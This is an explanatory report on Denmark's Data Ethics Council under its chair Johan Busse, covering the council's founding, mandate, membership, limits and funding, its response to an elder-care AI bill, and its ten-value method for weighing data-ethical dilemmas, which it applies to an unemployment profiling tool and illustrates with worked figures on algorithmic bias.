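# Johan Busse and Denmark's Data Ethics Council: founding, mandate and working methods

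## How the council was founded and who sits on it

The Danish government created the Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) in 2019. The council advises the Danish parliament (Folketing), ministers and public authorities on the ethics of using data and new technology, including artificial intelligence. It also tries to sustain public debate about how companies and the state use data. Johan Busse has chaired it from the beginning. He heads the first list of members, Justitsministeriet's *Medlemmer af Dataetisk Råd* (2019), which the Ministry of Justice drew up on 3 April 2019. He still spoke as chair on 11 September 2026 in Dataetisk Råd's *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), a press release on algorithms that treat some groups differently from others.

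Busse was the citizens' ombudsman (borgerrådgiver) of the City of Copenhagen when the ministers picked him. The office describes itself as an independent institution that the city set up in 2004 to improve dialogue between residents and the administration and to contribute to legal protection and openness (Borgerrådgiveren, 2025). The ombudsman explains the municipality's decisions to people who don't understand them and monitors the administration for the elected city council. According to a DK Nyt article about two later additions to the Data Ethics Council, Busse held the job for 15 years.

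Busse has since left his post as Copenhagen's ombudsman. By April 2026 he was head of legal at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, according to *Johan Busse har modtaget Retspolitisk Forenings ærespris, KAFKAT* (Olsen, 2026), an article on a prize that a legal policy association gave him for his ombudsman work. On 1 January 2026 Copenhagen had moved the ombudsman into a single unit with internal audit, the whistleblower office and the data protection adviser. Olsen treats the post as abolished, while Borgerrådgiveren (2026) says the city still has an ombudsman with the same tasks as before. Nobody disputes that the separate office is gone and the function remains. In a newspaper essay that Olsen quotes, Busse objected that the city council had reopened the function in a weaker form without any prior analysis. He also doubted that it mixes well with auditing, because auditors look mostly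 at figures and ombudsmen at language, details and the consequences for people. These changes did not affect his place on the Data Ethics Council, because its rules do not tie the chair to any particular job.

### Three plans for a council

The idea of a council came from more than one source, which helps explain its form. On 12 March 2018 the business minister, Brian Mikkelsen, appointed an expert group on data ethics as part of the government's strategy for digital growth. According to the announcement, the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *The Danish Government appoints new expert group on data ethics* (2018), he wanted proposals that would help Danish companies turn responsible use of data into a competitive advantage. Christiane Vejlø, a digital entrepreneur who had held senior posts in telecommunications, chaired the 12-member group. Many of the other members came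 from business, including the chief executive of the telecoms company TDC, a co-founder of the software firm Zendesk and an AI specialist at IBM. The group also included a physicist, a robotics professor and Gry Hasselbalch, co-founder of a think tank on data ethics.

In April 2018, after a scandal over Facebook's handling of data, the Alternative, a small environmentalist party, suggested an ethics council for privacy, data protection, AI and data law. The employment minister, Troels Lund Poulsen, said he was open to discussing it, according to Danish press reports relayed by the blogger Dissent (2018) in *Denmark considers ‘data ethics council’ in wake of Facebook scandal*. On 3 October two of the party's members, Josephine Fock and René Gade, put a motion for a data ethics council before the Folketing.

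The third plan was the government's and concerned the public sector. Research Professional News reported that on 24 October 2018 the government announced it would set up a data ethics council early the next year. The innovation minister, Sophie Løhde, said the council would recommend trustworthy ways to use data to develop public services. The announcement came one day before the first reading of the Alternative's motion, but it is hard to tell whether the motion led the government to act sooner.

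In November 2018, the Danish Expert Group on Data Ethics delivered its final report, *Data for the Benefit of the People*. The first of its nine recommendations is to create an independent Council for Data Ethics. The others include an oath for company directors and staff, a digital toolbox, a product seal, and a duty for the largest companies to describe their data ethics policy in their annual accounts.

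On 29 January 2019 the business ministry published a package for companies, Erhvervsministeriet's *Dataetiske tiltag for erhvervslivet* (2019), which included plans to look into guidance on data ethics for public purchasers. The next day the government issued the council's mandate, Finansministeriet's *Kommissorium for Dataetisk Råd* (2019), which sets out the council's purpose, tasks, limits and membership. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (Retsudvalget) finished its work on the Alternative's motion a week later. In Retsudvalget's *Beretning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om oprettelse af Det Dataetiske Råd* (2019), every party on the committee except the Danish People's Party noted broad support for a council and urged the government to act fast, although the mandate had already been issued. The government appointed the first members in early April, according to CBS's *Mikkel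 Flyverbom appointed member of Dataetisk råd (Data Ethics Council)* (2019), an announcement by Copenhagen Business School, which employed one of them.

### The council proposed and the council created

The expert group had imagined a body for business, whose members would act as ambassadors for data ethics among companies. They would advise institutions such as the Danish Growth Fund on setting money aside for business ideas built on data ethics, screen those ideas, maintain the oath and the toolbox, and help develop the seal. A few proposed tasks were broader, such as advising the government on critical data infrastructure in transport and utilities, and examining dilemmas over health data. But the group focused on companies because the minister had asked about them, and it wrote that somebody needed to take up the public sector as well.

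The government either took that hint or had already decided in October. The council it created covers both sectors and advises parliament as well as ministers, but it lost nearly all the hands-on work with products and start-ups. Its mandate includes no oath, seal or innovation contest. The toolbox went to the Danish Business Authority, a government agency, to which the council may offer comments and advice. The annual report to the government remained almost unchanged, as did the aim of making responsible data use a competitive advantage at home and abroad.

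The two texts also define data ethics differently. The expert group defined it as an organisation's active decision to go beyond what data protection law requires and ensure that nobody uses knowledge from data against the legitimate interests of a person or group. The mandate defines it as the ethical side of the relation between technology and citizens' basic rights, their legal protection and society's basic values. This second definition suits an advisory council better because it sets out a subject for discussion without deciding the outcome, whereas the first gives a company a standard to meet.

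The council's subject is also broad and includes data that identify no one. The mandate lists examples such as skewed training data for machine learning, products designed to be addictive, new uses of data in insurance, and robots in customer service. The government included them because such uses of data often end up being about people anyway.

### Purpose, tracks and tasks

The mandate makes the council a forum where people can discuss the benefits of new technology alongside citizens' rights, legal protection and society's basic values, and a permanent home for efforts to support responsible data use. It gives slightly more weight to the benefits. The government described the lawful use of data as decisive for the development of society, and added that the council must respect society's need to use data and exploit what technology makes possible. The mandate therefore offers little support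 for using the council to slow digitalisation.

The argument for combining the commercial aim with the protective one rests on trust. Data can help companies grow and make public administration more efficient, but only if people trust those who handle it. That trust depends on responsible conduct and on open debate about drawbacks as well as benefits. Ethics therefore protects citizens and also serves business, so the government could ask one council to look after both. This reasoning holds as long as what earns trust also protects people. It is less useful when a safeguard costs companies money and customers do not notice it.

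Two tracks of work follow from this purpose. The first is to create debate and public attention around data-ethical dilemmas. The government listed the technologies it had in mind for this track in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, and included machine learning, deep learning and artificial intelligence. The council therefore needed no new authority to take up generative AI when it arrived. *En kort indkøring til Dataetisk Råd* (Busse, 2023), a presentation to parliament's digitalisation committee in February 2023, already included recommendations on tools such as ChatGPT among the year's priorities.

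The second track is to support responsible and sustainable data use in business and the public sector. Busse included the competitive advantage here, along with trust in public digitalisation and advice to parliament, authorities and companies. But he had opened the presentation by saying that data ethics applies in the real world and secures the rights of real people.

The council's activities in 2025 illustrate how the tracks differ. For the first, members and staff talked with more than 500 young people at a youth political festival. For the second, the council published a conversation game and a guide for managers on the use of employee data at work. *Årsrapport 2025*, the annual report of Nationalt Center for Etik (the National Centre for Ethics), the state institution that supports the council, covers both.

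The mandate breaks the work down into five tasks. The council must:

1. advise the Folketing, ministers and public authorities on data-ethical questions, also in light of the benefits that data and new technology can bring, and tell authorities about possible new measures in their own fields;
2. follow how society uses data and new technology, and issue recommendations, reports and statements on questions of general principle;
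3. inform the public and stimulate debate about data-ethical problems;
4. give the government an annual report on its recommendations and activities, and support a culture of deliberate decisions about data in companies and public bodies;
5. act as a sounding board for authorities, for example on the ethical principles in the national AI strategy or on the Business Authority's toolbox.

The council may choose its own topics within this frame, and the government may ask it to look at others. For 2026 the council chose AI in social services cases, digital sovereignty, and data ethics tools for health professionals and companies.

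### Seats and appointments

Three ministers share the power to fill the council, and parliament has a smaller part. The government changed the formula once, when it revised the mandate on 9 March 2020:

| Who chooses | January 2019 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice minister, after consulting the other two ministers (the chair) | 1 | 1 |
| Justice minister | 3 | 3 |
| Business minister | 3 | 3 |
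| Innovation minister (2019), finance minister (2020) | 3 | 3 |
| Legal Affairs Committee nominates, justice minister appoints | 2 | 3 |
| The three ministers together | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 15 |

The committee got its third seat long before the revision. It asked for the seat in a letter of 26 April 2019, and the justice minister, Søren Pape Poulsen, agreed four days later in Justitsministeriet's *Dataetisk Råd* (2019). For most of a year, the council had room for 13 people under a mandate that provided for 12.

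The ministers must choose members primarily for their practical or technical knowledge of how public bodies or companies use technology. The government set this priority so that the council could give decision-makers concrete help. The second criterion is research experience or an interest in how law, philosophy, ethics and technology connect, which leaves room for laypeople and representatives of civil society.

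The ten people on the April 2019 list look very much like the choices of three different ministries. The business minister chose three people from private companies: Vejlø, by then running a media company; Mikkel Holm Sørensen, who headed the consultancy /KL.7 and had sat with Vejlø in the expert group; and Jesper Bæk Overgaard, who worked with data and advanced analytics at TDC. The justice minister chose Jonas Christoffersen, director of the Institute for Human Rights, where Busse now works, and two professors, Mikkel Flyverbom and Janne Rothmar Herrmann. The innovation minister chose Thomas Senderovitz, head of the Danish Medicines Agency; Camilla Gregersen, chair of a union for academics; and Rikke Hvilshøj, chief executive of the IT association DANSK IT.

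Hvilshøj's association, DANSK IT, had backed the idea of a council early on and wanted members from a broad range of professions who could deal with technical, ethical and legal dilemmas. The members do come from a broad range of professions, but the council's mandate excludes questions of law. Overgaard and Holm Sørensen easily meet the first criterion for membership, practical knowledge. A human rights director or a union chair fits more naturally under the second, so the ministers seem to have applied the ranking to the group as a whole rather than to each seat.

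The two joint seats of 2020 went to Eik Møller, chief executive of the municipality of Ballerup, and Arne Grevsen, deputy chair of the Danish Trade Union Confederation, whose backgrounds broadened the council's membership. Municipalities run many of the services in which Danes encounter public digital systems, but the ministers had not previously chosen a municipal manager. Møller told DK Nyt that good data ethics is needed because digital solutions are meant both to help citizens and to let staff work more efficiently.

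At the end of 2025 the council had 16 members including the chair, according to Nationalt Center for Etik, one more than the 2020 formula allows. Either the government has changed the rules again or the ministers have made an appointment outside them. Responsibility for the secretariat passed from the three ministers to the health minister in May 2022, as Justitsministeriet has confirmed. The council's purpose and two tracks have not changed, and its press release of September 2026 still gives them in the 2019 wording.

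Members serve for four years, which the ministers can extend once. Busse joined in April 2019, so his first term ended in April 2023 and he must be in his second. Unless the government has relaxed the limit, the council will need a new chair around April 2027.

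## Independence, limits and the role in public debate

The mandate states in one short sentence that the council is independent of the government, and in the next requires it to work with the relevant ministries. It defines neither independence nor this cooperation, so how independent the council is depends on practical matters such as who chooses its topics and who employs its staff.

The council can choose any topic within its remit, and the mandate gives ministers no say over its recommendations. But ministers appoint the members and decide whether to extend their terms, so a member who hopes for a second term depends on people the council advises. The mandate also does not prohibit dismissing a member early. The government wrote the mandate and has already revised it once, so a later government could rewrite the sentence on the council's independence.

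### The secretariat

For the first three years, three ministries ran the secretariat jointly: the Ministry of Justice, the Ministry of Finance through its Agency for Digital Government, and the business ministry through the Danish Business Authority. The civil servants who prepared the council's work therefore belonged to ministries it was supposed to advise.

The National Centre for Ethics (Nationalt Center for Etik) opened on 1 January 2022. The council joined it through a royal resolution, by which the Danish monarch formally moves responsibilities between ministers on the government's advice. In its report on 2022, the centre explained that innovation in the life sciences and growing digitalisation were blurring the old divisions between bioethics, health ethics, data ethics and research ethics. Its director, Christa Lundgaard Kjøller, made the same point about artificial intelligence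 in an interview with Jensen (2022) in *Konference*, an announcement of a conference on ethics and AI.

The centre answers to the Ministry of the Interior and Health, whose permanent secretary signs its annual report. According to Nationalt Center for Etik's *Årsrapport 2024*, the centre had 40.7 full-time posts in 2024 and spent DKK 5.6 million on data ethics, about 14 per cent of its costs. If the council's share of the staff matched its share of the costs, five or six people worked for it. The rest served the older Council on Ethics (Det Etiske Råd) and the committees that review medical research.

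After the move, the council no longer came under the ministries responsible for policing, digital administration and business, but the health ministry still has some influence over it. Each year the ministry agrees targets with the centre, some of which concern the council's output. One target for 2025 was for the council to publish material on "AI and welfare" and on "AI, surveillance and behavioural influence". The council had already chosen AI and welfare and AI and behaviour as topics at the end of 2024, so the ministry seems to have adopted the council's plans rather than imposed its own. Such a target requires the council to publish something but does not prescribe its conclusions. The same agreement also obliges the centre to carry out any staff cuts that follow from a budget review, which probably gives the ministry more influence over the council than the targets do.

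Sharing a secretariat also has a drawback. In 2022 the national research ethics committee, which the centre also serves, worked on legal provisions to give researchers easier access to health data, including real-time data for machine learning. That October the Data Ethics Council answered a consultation on amending the same law to make the use of health data more flexible. The council's staff apparently had to help assess changes that their colleagues had promoted.

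In March 2025 Nationalt Center for Etik pointed out that the council's funding would run out at the end of the year and that politicians had yet to decide what came next. The council was still publishing in 2026, so it must have received more money. Uncertain funding gives a body a reason to avoid annoying those who pay for it. Yet in December 2025, the last month of the old funding, the council called for a ban on the most intrusive police uses of facial recognition and criticised a government bill on elder care. The uncertainty does not seem to have made it more cautious, unless it already knew that the money was coming.

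### What the council may not do

The council's mandate excludes areas that other bodies already cover. Datatilsynet, the Danish Data Protection Agency, supervises compliance with Denmark's data protection rules, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The council therefore may not take over Datatilsynet's work, discuss legal problems in legislation, or take a position, even indirectly, on individual cases or on whether someone has obeyed the law. The government also excluded research projects in the research ethics committee system, because those committees already decide whether health research is ethically sound.

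The council cannot rule on individual cases, such as a resident's complaint that a municipality has misused her data. This limit is a change for Busse, its chair, who worked close to decisions about individual people as Copenhagen's ombudsman.

The council may discuss a technology in general terms even when that technology figures in a live case. The government gave the example that while Datatilsynet is handling a case, the council should not comment on what counts as good data processing under the GDPR, but may still discuss the technology. In September 2022 the council commented in newspaper opinion pages in connection with the Chromebook case, a dispute over schools' use of Google's laptops and software in which Datatilsynet was involved. It could do so as long as it discussed the technology in schools and left the legality of any municipality's contract to the agency.

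Dataetisk Råd has more room to comment on cases that have ended. In 2022 the Danish Board of Equal Treatment considered a profiling tool that the national labour market agency used to estimate which newly unemployed people risked long-term unemployment. The tool took account of "non-Western origin", and the board found no unlawful discrimination. In September 2026 the council cited the case, without disputing the ruling, to illustrate that a lawful use of data is not necessarily ethically defensible. The exclusion of legal questions limits the council less than one might expect, because many of its subjects are uses of data that are already legal.

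The boundary between the Data Ethics Council and the Council on Ethics is less clear. The Council on Ethics dates from 1987 and deals with biotechnology, gene technology, health care and biomedical research. Under the mandate, the Data Ethics Council handles general ethical questions about data, but the older council can still take up similar questions when they concern, for example, research on health data or the collection of health information. The government told the two councils to cooperate and avoid duplicating work.

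AI in health care fits both descriptions. In early 2022 the Council on Ethics had a project on AI in diagnosis and treatment, but paused it to deal with surrogacy and organ donation. Three years later the Data Ethics Council ran its own project on AI in health and welfare. One centre serves both councils, so its staff can at least anticipate overlap, and the councils often work together. They answered a consultation on health apps jointly in 2024. The Data Ethics Council also invited parliament's digitalisation committee to a meeting of the EU's national ethics councils, which the two councils hosted at the National Museum in November 2025 (Dataetisk Råd, *Invitation*, 2025).

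### The elder-care bill

The bill on AI in elder care tested these limits. It followed a plan by the City of Copenhagen to use AI to predict which residents would need, and benefit from, rehabilitation training. In 2023 Datatilsynet concluded that existing law allowed the municipality to develop and retrain such a system with personal data, but was not a clear enough basis for using it, because that would intrude further into people's lives.

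The Ministry for the Elderly tried to fill the gap with a bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af ældreloven*, which was out for consultation from 21 November to 19 December 2025. The bill would let the minister set rules on developing and using AI or "similar digital solutions" when necessary for a task under the elder-care act. A second provision would let the minister open up health information and other confidential data that municipalities record when they treat patients. The ministry had in mind speech recognition that saves staff from typing notes, and systems that warn of falls, early illness or readmission to hospital. It planned for the law to take effect on 1 July 2026.

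The council responded on 16 December although, as it noted, it was not on the ministry's consultation list. The response, which Busse signed, welcomed the aim of creating a clear legal basis (Dataetisk Råd, 2025). But it said that the power was very broad, that the data could be very sensitive, and that the provision could work as a substitute for citizens' consent. The council found it troubling in principle to transfer so much power from parliament to the government without parliamentary checks. It suggested, for example, that the minister should first have to consult the committees on digitalisation, elder care and legal affairs.

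The council also demanded that municipalities introduce AI only where they can document a concrete benefit, primarily for citizens or staff, and only where it is the most proportionate way to solve the problem. It wanted them to keep evaluating whether the benefit appears and to have criteria for stopping a project that fails its purpose or does unintended harm. It also asked them to make responsibility clear in each phase and to tell people what a system does, why the municipality uses it and what consequences it may have.

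The council was pleased that Ældreministeriet did not intend the power to cover AI that makes decisions by itself, and that decisions under the act would always require an individual assessment. Its reservation was that the ministry had put this in the explanatory notes and not in the provision. The notes also allow decision support, in which software profiles a person and may propose a decision to a caseworker. The council warned that such profiling can affect decisions indirectly and asked for safeguards against stigma, unreasonable differences in treatment and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

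It is easy to argue that the council exceeded its mandate, which excludes legal problems in legislation. The council proposed changes to the text of a bill concerning how much power parliament may delegate to a minister, a classic question of public law. Read literally, the exclusion seems to cover such proposals.

The council probably stayed within its mandate, which names citizens' rights and society's basic values as its subject. It argued from privacy, self-determination and democratic legitimacy, and did not claim that the bill broke the GDPR or the constitution. Its remark about consent also makes more sense as ethics than as law, since the ministry based the data use on public tasks and important public interests, which do not require consent under the GDPR. A stricter reading of the mandate would conflict with the council's task of advising parliament and with its practice of responding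 to some consultations. Authorities and other bodies sent it 29 consultation letters in 2022, and it answered five. The proposal for parliamentary checks comes closest to exceeding the mandate, because it concerns who should make the rules more than how anyone should use data.

The response had no visible effect on the bill in the first weeks. On 3 February 2026 the government still planned to introduce it in the second half of that month, according to Statsministeriet's *Status for lovforslag mv. 2025/26* (2026). The same list included a new, broader bill, due in late March, on public authorities' use of personal data to develop and run AI. That bill would raise many of the same questions well beyond elder care. By 3 June Denmark had a new government, according to Computerworld's *Hun er Danmarks nye digitaliseringsminister* (2026). It is unclear what happened to the elder-care bill after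 February or whether anyone took up the council's proposals.

On 21 January 2026 the council publicised its elder-care response and another on health data under a headline calling for a stop to broad access to health data. The headline was blunter than the elder-care response, which had begun by supporting the bill's purpose.

### Taking the argument to the public

Busse had shown the same mixture of support and caution three years earlier, when he presented the council to parliament's digitalisation committee on 1 February 2023. He told the committee that technological progress brings many opportunities but also dilemmas, and that the council exists to support an ethically sustainable use of those opportunities. He connected data ethics to rights and to trust in authorities, companies and one another. He used Smitte|stop, the Danish contact-tracing app from the coronavirus pandemic, as an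 example of considering ethics from the start. He closed by inviting suggestions for changes, since society would have to keep debating the subject.

He also showed the committee an excerpt from a population survey that the council published six days later, on 7 February. The council had worked with the analysis firm Analyse & Tal to map what data digital services collect and what Danes know and think about it. The study combined a close look at the data of eight individuals with a broader survey of the population. The eight individuals were too few to represent the country, but their data could reveal practices that most users never see. The survey could indicate how widespread a view was.

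The council also produced material for the general public. In December 2022 it and the educational publisher Alinea launched teaching material for primary and lower secondary schools, which used short films, short stories and debate exercises to help pupils recognise data-ethical dilemmas in their own lives, especially those connected with identity. The same month the council started a campaign to encourage parents who were interested in technology to think about the dilemmas in their children's digital lives. The campaign's name, *Eftertechsom*, is a pun on the Danish word for thoughtful. According to Nationalt Center for Etik, it reached almost a million Danes on Instagram, in a country of about six million, though that figure doesn't measure whether any parents changed their minds.

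The council has taken part in the youth political festival Ungdommens Folkemøde several times. In 2022 it arranged speed-dating about dilemmas and a debate about the metaverse. In 2024 more than 300 young people joined its debates there on subjects such as ChatGPT in school, deepfakes and AI friends on social media. That autumn the council held a national dialogue on generative AI with the foundation Democracy X and TrygFonden, in which 361 young people took part.

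The more than 500 young people who talked with the council at the 2025 festival described AI as a useful tool but far from a replacement for their own effort, responsibility and personal voice. The council concluded that their use of AI was more nuanced than the public debate often suggests. This is plausible, but young people who talk about AI with an ethics council at a political festival may be more reflective than average, and may say what they think the council wants to hear. The conversations are therefore better evidence of how young people explain their use of AI than of how most of them use it for homework.

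### What a council without powers can change

The council cannot block a system, fine a company or require a minister to reply. A ministry can also leave it off the consultation list for a bill, as happened in 2025 with a bill on AI and health data. Consultations usually come after officials have chosen a solution and written the text. Brit Ross Winthereik, a professor at the IT University of Copenhagen, told Jensen she wanted ethics to be the foundation of digital development and not a spice added at the end. When a public system is imprecise, she said, the companies that build it can answer that the AI needs more data and training, and citizens become guinea pigs in the meantime. She asked how anyone would hold the companies to account, which advice alone does not do.

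One defence of a council of this kind is that it works earlier and less visibly than a regulator. Kjøller told Jensen that the centre wanted ethics to be considered earlier in decision-making, and the council has gained access to some of the places where this could happen. In 2024 it sat on a police advisory board on facial recognition, took part in working groups on implementing the EU's AI Act and advised the digitalisation ministry on its strategy. It later asked for limits on the police, despite having sat on the advisory board.

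The council's access is easier to document than its influence. The clearest sign that its views were taken up is in health care. The council responded to a consultation on the report of a commission on the structure of the health service, arguing that data ethics should be central to the service's digitalisation. According to Nationalt Center for Etik, the government later mentioned the council's perspectives in its health reform. This is the centre's own account of its work, and the mention does not commit the government to act on those perspectives.

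The official targets do not help much, because they mostly measure activity. For 2024 the council was supposed to gather a European network on data ethics, lead the drafting of the network's activity plan for 2025 and present its ideas for the cooperation to parliament's digitalisation committee. The centre marked the target as met, citing a summit in Copenhagen with participants from several European countries and presentations of the council's work, but it did not mention the plan.

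## The council's method for weighing data-ethical dilemmas

The Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) cannot order anyone to change a system, but it can teach people how to think about one. In October 2021 it published a guide for this purpose, *Dataetik* (2021), whose subtitle means "how to do it". The guide is for anyone who plans or runs a data project in a company or public body. Busse wrote in the foreword that many people found data ethics abstract and hard to apply. He hoped the guide would help people see advantages, drawbacks and unintended consequences, and so make better-informed decisions.

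The council distinguishes data ethics from law. Anyone who handles data must follow the GDPR and the Danish data protection act, but what the law permits is not always good or right. As in the mandate, data ethics also covers data that identify no one, for example when software removes social media posts and may limit free expression.

The council calls a use of data a data-ethical dilemma when there are considerations both for and against it and it conflicts with at least one central value. For example, a hospital faces a dilemma if it wants to train software on patient records to detect cancer earlier. Losing patient records to hackers is a serious problem but not a dilemma, because there are no considerations in favour of the leak. The council's method is for dilemmas, where rejecting the use also has disadvantages.

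### Ten values

The council recommends that people keep ten values in mind when they work with data:

| Value | What the council asks of those who use data |
|---|---|
| Welfare | Respect social conditions, society and democracy |
| Dignity | Do not harm individuals, and put people before commercial and institutional interests |
| Privacy | Collect, share and store as little personal data as possible |
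| Self-determination | Support informed choices and give people control over their own data |
| Equality | Do not discriminate or reproduce prejudice, and see that vulnerable people benefit |
| Freedom | Respect freedoms such as expression, religion, assembly and association |
| Legal protection | Respect the basic guarantees that protect people's legal rights |
| Transparency | Explain the purpose, workings and limits of a system, and justify the patterns behind its results |
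| Security | Keep data safe and systems reliable, and watch for errors and social harm |
| Accountability | Make clear at every stage which people answer for the consequences |

The council does not rank the values. Most of them give reasons for caution, while users consider benefits such as higher productivity or less disease later, when they list the arguments for their project. Some of the wording is strict for a weighing exercise. Under equality, the council writes that data use must not discriminate on grounds such as ethnicity, gender or disability. But it later asks users about *unjustified* differences in treatment and *unnecessary* bias, which implies that some differences are acceptable. It is not clear when a value sets a limit and when it is one consideration among several.

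Busse used the list at an open hearing on health data held by the parliamentary committees on digitalisation and health on 12 April 2023. In his slides, *Åben høring om anvendelse af sundhedsdata* (Busse, 2023), he showed all ten values and then picked out privacy, self-determination, transparency, freedom and dignity. These five mostly concern patients' control over information about themselves, a natural focus for a debate about who may use health records. But choosing the relevant values can steer the result before the weighing begins. Busse's selection leaves out security, although a leak is one of the worst things that can happen to a health record, and equality, although an algorithm may work less well for some patients than for others.

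### The five steps applied to an unemployment tool

The national employment agency's tool for profiling newly unemployed people is a good test case for the method. The agency introduced it in 2014, according to Ligebehandlingsnævnet, the Board of Equal Treatment. Kammeradvokaten (2019), the government's legal adviser, explained in a note for the agency that job centres were to use the tool, through the public job site Jobnet, to assess each unemployed person's risk of long-term unemployment. One of its criteria was "non-Western origin". The agency built the tool years before the guide existed, so it cannot be blamed for not following the guide's steps.

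The council's first step is to identify which data a project uses, how it handles them and what it should achieve. Users note where the data come from, whether they are trustworthy and representative, how long the organisation keeps them and who else receives them. They also note whether the result will be an automatic decision or a prediction about how groups of people behave. The employment agency could state its purpose easily, but would have had more trouble with the type of data. The council counts race and ethnic origin as sensitive, but Kammeradvokaten concluded that "origin", as the tool used it, was not sensitive because it was not "ethnic origin" under the GDPR. The lawyers were answering a narrow legal question. An official who copied their answer into the first step would miss what makes the case difficult, because a jobseeker whom a computer has sorted as non-Western is unlikely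 to care about the distinction.

Next, users analyse the arguments for and against the project. The council wants them to describe specifically who would benefit and to check that the data can realistically deliver that benefit. In this case, the benefit was uncertain. According to Dataethics.eu, a think tank, 16 job centres tested the tool from January 2016 to June 2017, and half of them said it added nothing to their decisions, though it may have helped the others.

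Users consider how the project could harm individuals and society, now and in future. They ask whether people can understand the system and complain about it, whether vulnerable people gain from it, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. In the unemployment case, equality and dignity are the values most obviously at risk. Retsinformation, the state's legal database, includes a complaint from a jobseeker who found that officials had used his ethnic origin to assess his risk of long-term unemployment and choose his job support. He felt insulted and objected to dividing jobseekers into Western and non-Western.

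The third step is to weigh these considerations, for which the council gives two tests. One is whether less intrusive data or methods could do the same job. The agency could have compared the tool's predictions with and without origin and dropped the criterion if the results barely changed. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, found that employment histories that German public employment services routinely collect can predict long-term unemployment with competitive accuracy. This finding makes the comparison worth doing, though it does not prove that the Danish tool could have managed without origin.

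The other test is how heavy the opposing considerations are. The council gives only a little guidance on this. It says that public health normally weighs heavily, while money and efficiency weigh less, but adds that such generalisations are difficult. Its rule is that the more negative consequences a use of data has, and the more intense they are, the stronger the reasons for it must be.

Preventing long-term unemployment is a strong reason for using origin, and a better one than saving caseworkers' time. But the origin criterion affects everyone in the category, including people who would have found a job within a month, and the trial showed no clear gain. On this evidence, the reasons for using origin look too weak under the council's rule. That might change with proof that the criterion got help to many people the tool would otherwise have missed.

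In the fourth step, users should choose the solution with the most reasonable balance and speak up against unethical ones. For those still in doubt, the council suggests informal questions, such as whether they would use the technology themselves or let their child use it, and whether they could publish their method. The question about personal use fits an app better than a public system, because a caseworker may be happy to use a risk score that she would hate to have applied to herself. Officials at the employment agency would have learned more by asking whether they could explain to a jobseeker, face to face, why her family's origin counted. An organisation that goes ahead despite the drawbacks should be open about them and explain what it chose and what it rejected.

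The last step is to keep evaluating, because after launch a system can miss its goal, leak data or turn out to treat groups differently. Users of the method decide when to repeat the steps and who is responsible for doing so. The unemployment tool went through a trial, but Dataethics.eu reports that the agency then introduced the legislation it needed for nationwide use. The council gives no rule for when a disappointing evaluation should end a project, which seems to be a gap in the method.

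On 3 June 2020 the Danish Institute for Human Rights complained to the Board of Equal Treatment about the origin criterion (Institut for Menneskerettigheder, *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet*, 2020). The complaint failed, and the employment minister sent the board's decision to parliament with a letter of 24 June 2022 (Beskæftigelsesministeren, *Afgørelse fra Ligebehandlingsnævnet og udtalelse fra Datatilsynet om profilafklaringsværktøjet*, 2022). The letter also mentions a closure by the agency, so at least part of the tool had apparently gone out of use by then. Someone who follows the council's method can fully accept the board's ruling and still think the agency should have left origin out.

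### Why bias is hard to remove

Leaving origin out would not have made the tool free of bias. In September 2026 the council published an explainer on algorithmic bias, which it prepared with Professor Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and a centre for the study of discrimination at Aarhus University. Dataetisk Råd lists four ways in which bias can arise:

- **Data about groups:** the algorithm takes account of which group a person belongs to.
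- **Assessments:** it rates one group differently from another, for example as a higher risk.
- **Precision:** its results are more often correct for one group.
- **Types of error:** it makes more false alarms in one group, or overlooks more people in another.

The unemployment tool openly used data about groups. Without that data, it could still have rated people of non-Western origin as higher risk, because other information, such as work history, may differ between the groups. If origin improves the predictions, removing it can also make them less precise, possibly for the same people the change is meant to protect.

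The council's central point is that removing all forms of bias at once is often difficult and sometimes impossible. Some invented figures show why. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 unemployed people, and long-term unemployment is more common in group A than in group B. In each group, the tool finds 80 per cent of those at risk, and 80 per cent of the people it flags are at risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
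|---|---|---|
| Become long-term unemployed | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Of these, the tool misses | 100 | 40 |
| Do not become long-term unemployed | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, the tool wrongly flags | 100 | 40 |
| Share of them wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The tool is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of people at risk in each. But among people who would have found work in time, it wrongly flags one in five in group A and one in twenty in group B.

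Nobody has to program this difference into the tool, because it follows from the arithmetic. Let *r* be the share of a group who become long-term unemployed, *s* the share of those people whom the tool finds, and *q* the share of its flags that are correct. The correct flags make up *r* × *s* of the group, and for each of them there are (1 − *q*)/*q* wrong ones. Dividing by the people who do not become long-term unemployed gives the false-alarm rate:

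false-alarm rate = *s* × (1 − *q*)/*q* × *r*/(1 − *r*)

When *s* and *q* are both 0.8, the rate is 0.2 × *r*/(1 − *r*), or 20 per cent when *r* is 0.5 and 5 per cent when *r* is 0.2. If the tool makes some false alarms, and *s* and *q* are the same for both groups, then groups with different *r* must have different false-alarm rates.

The agency could make the false alarm rates equal in two ways. It could lower group A's rate to 5 per cent, which means wrongly flagging only 25 people there. If 80 per cent of flags must still be correct, it could then flag only 125 people in total in group A. The tool would find 100 of the 500 people at risk and miss 400, instead of missing 100. Or the agency could let group B's rate rise to 20 per cent, which is 160 people. If the tool still found 160 people at risk there, half of its flags in group B would be wrong, making a flag less reliable than in group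 A. A more accurate tool would reduce these errors, but the agency would still face the choice.

Overlooking someone is the more serious error if being flagged leads to a useful course, but a false alarm is worse if it leads to compulsory meetings and suspicion. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which examined a Swedish welfare algorithm, writes in *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* that researchers have defined statistical fairness in dozens of ways, some of them incompatible. It found that governments often prefer measures of how reliable the predictions are, while civil rights groups often look at who bears the burden of investigations. Kern, Bach and colleagues found that different policies for classifying jobseekers had very different consequences for fairness, and they called for rigorous audits before anyone uses such models.

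Busse drew a similar conclusion when the council published its explainer, saying that no simple button removes bias, so authorities and companies must understand which forms they accept and which they reject when they adopt an algorithm. In his view, the important question is usually "which forms of bias we as a society are willing to live with", rather than whether an algorithm has bias. His argument follows from the arithmetic only for the bias that remains after developers have done their work properly. Poor or unrepresentative data can also cause bias, and an agency should not defend that bias as a difficult trade-off.

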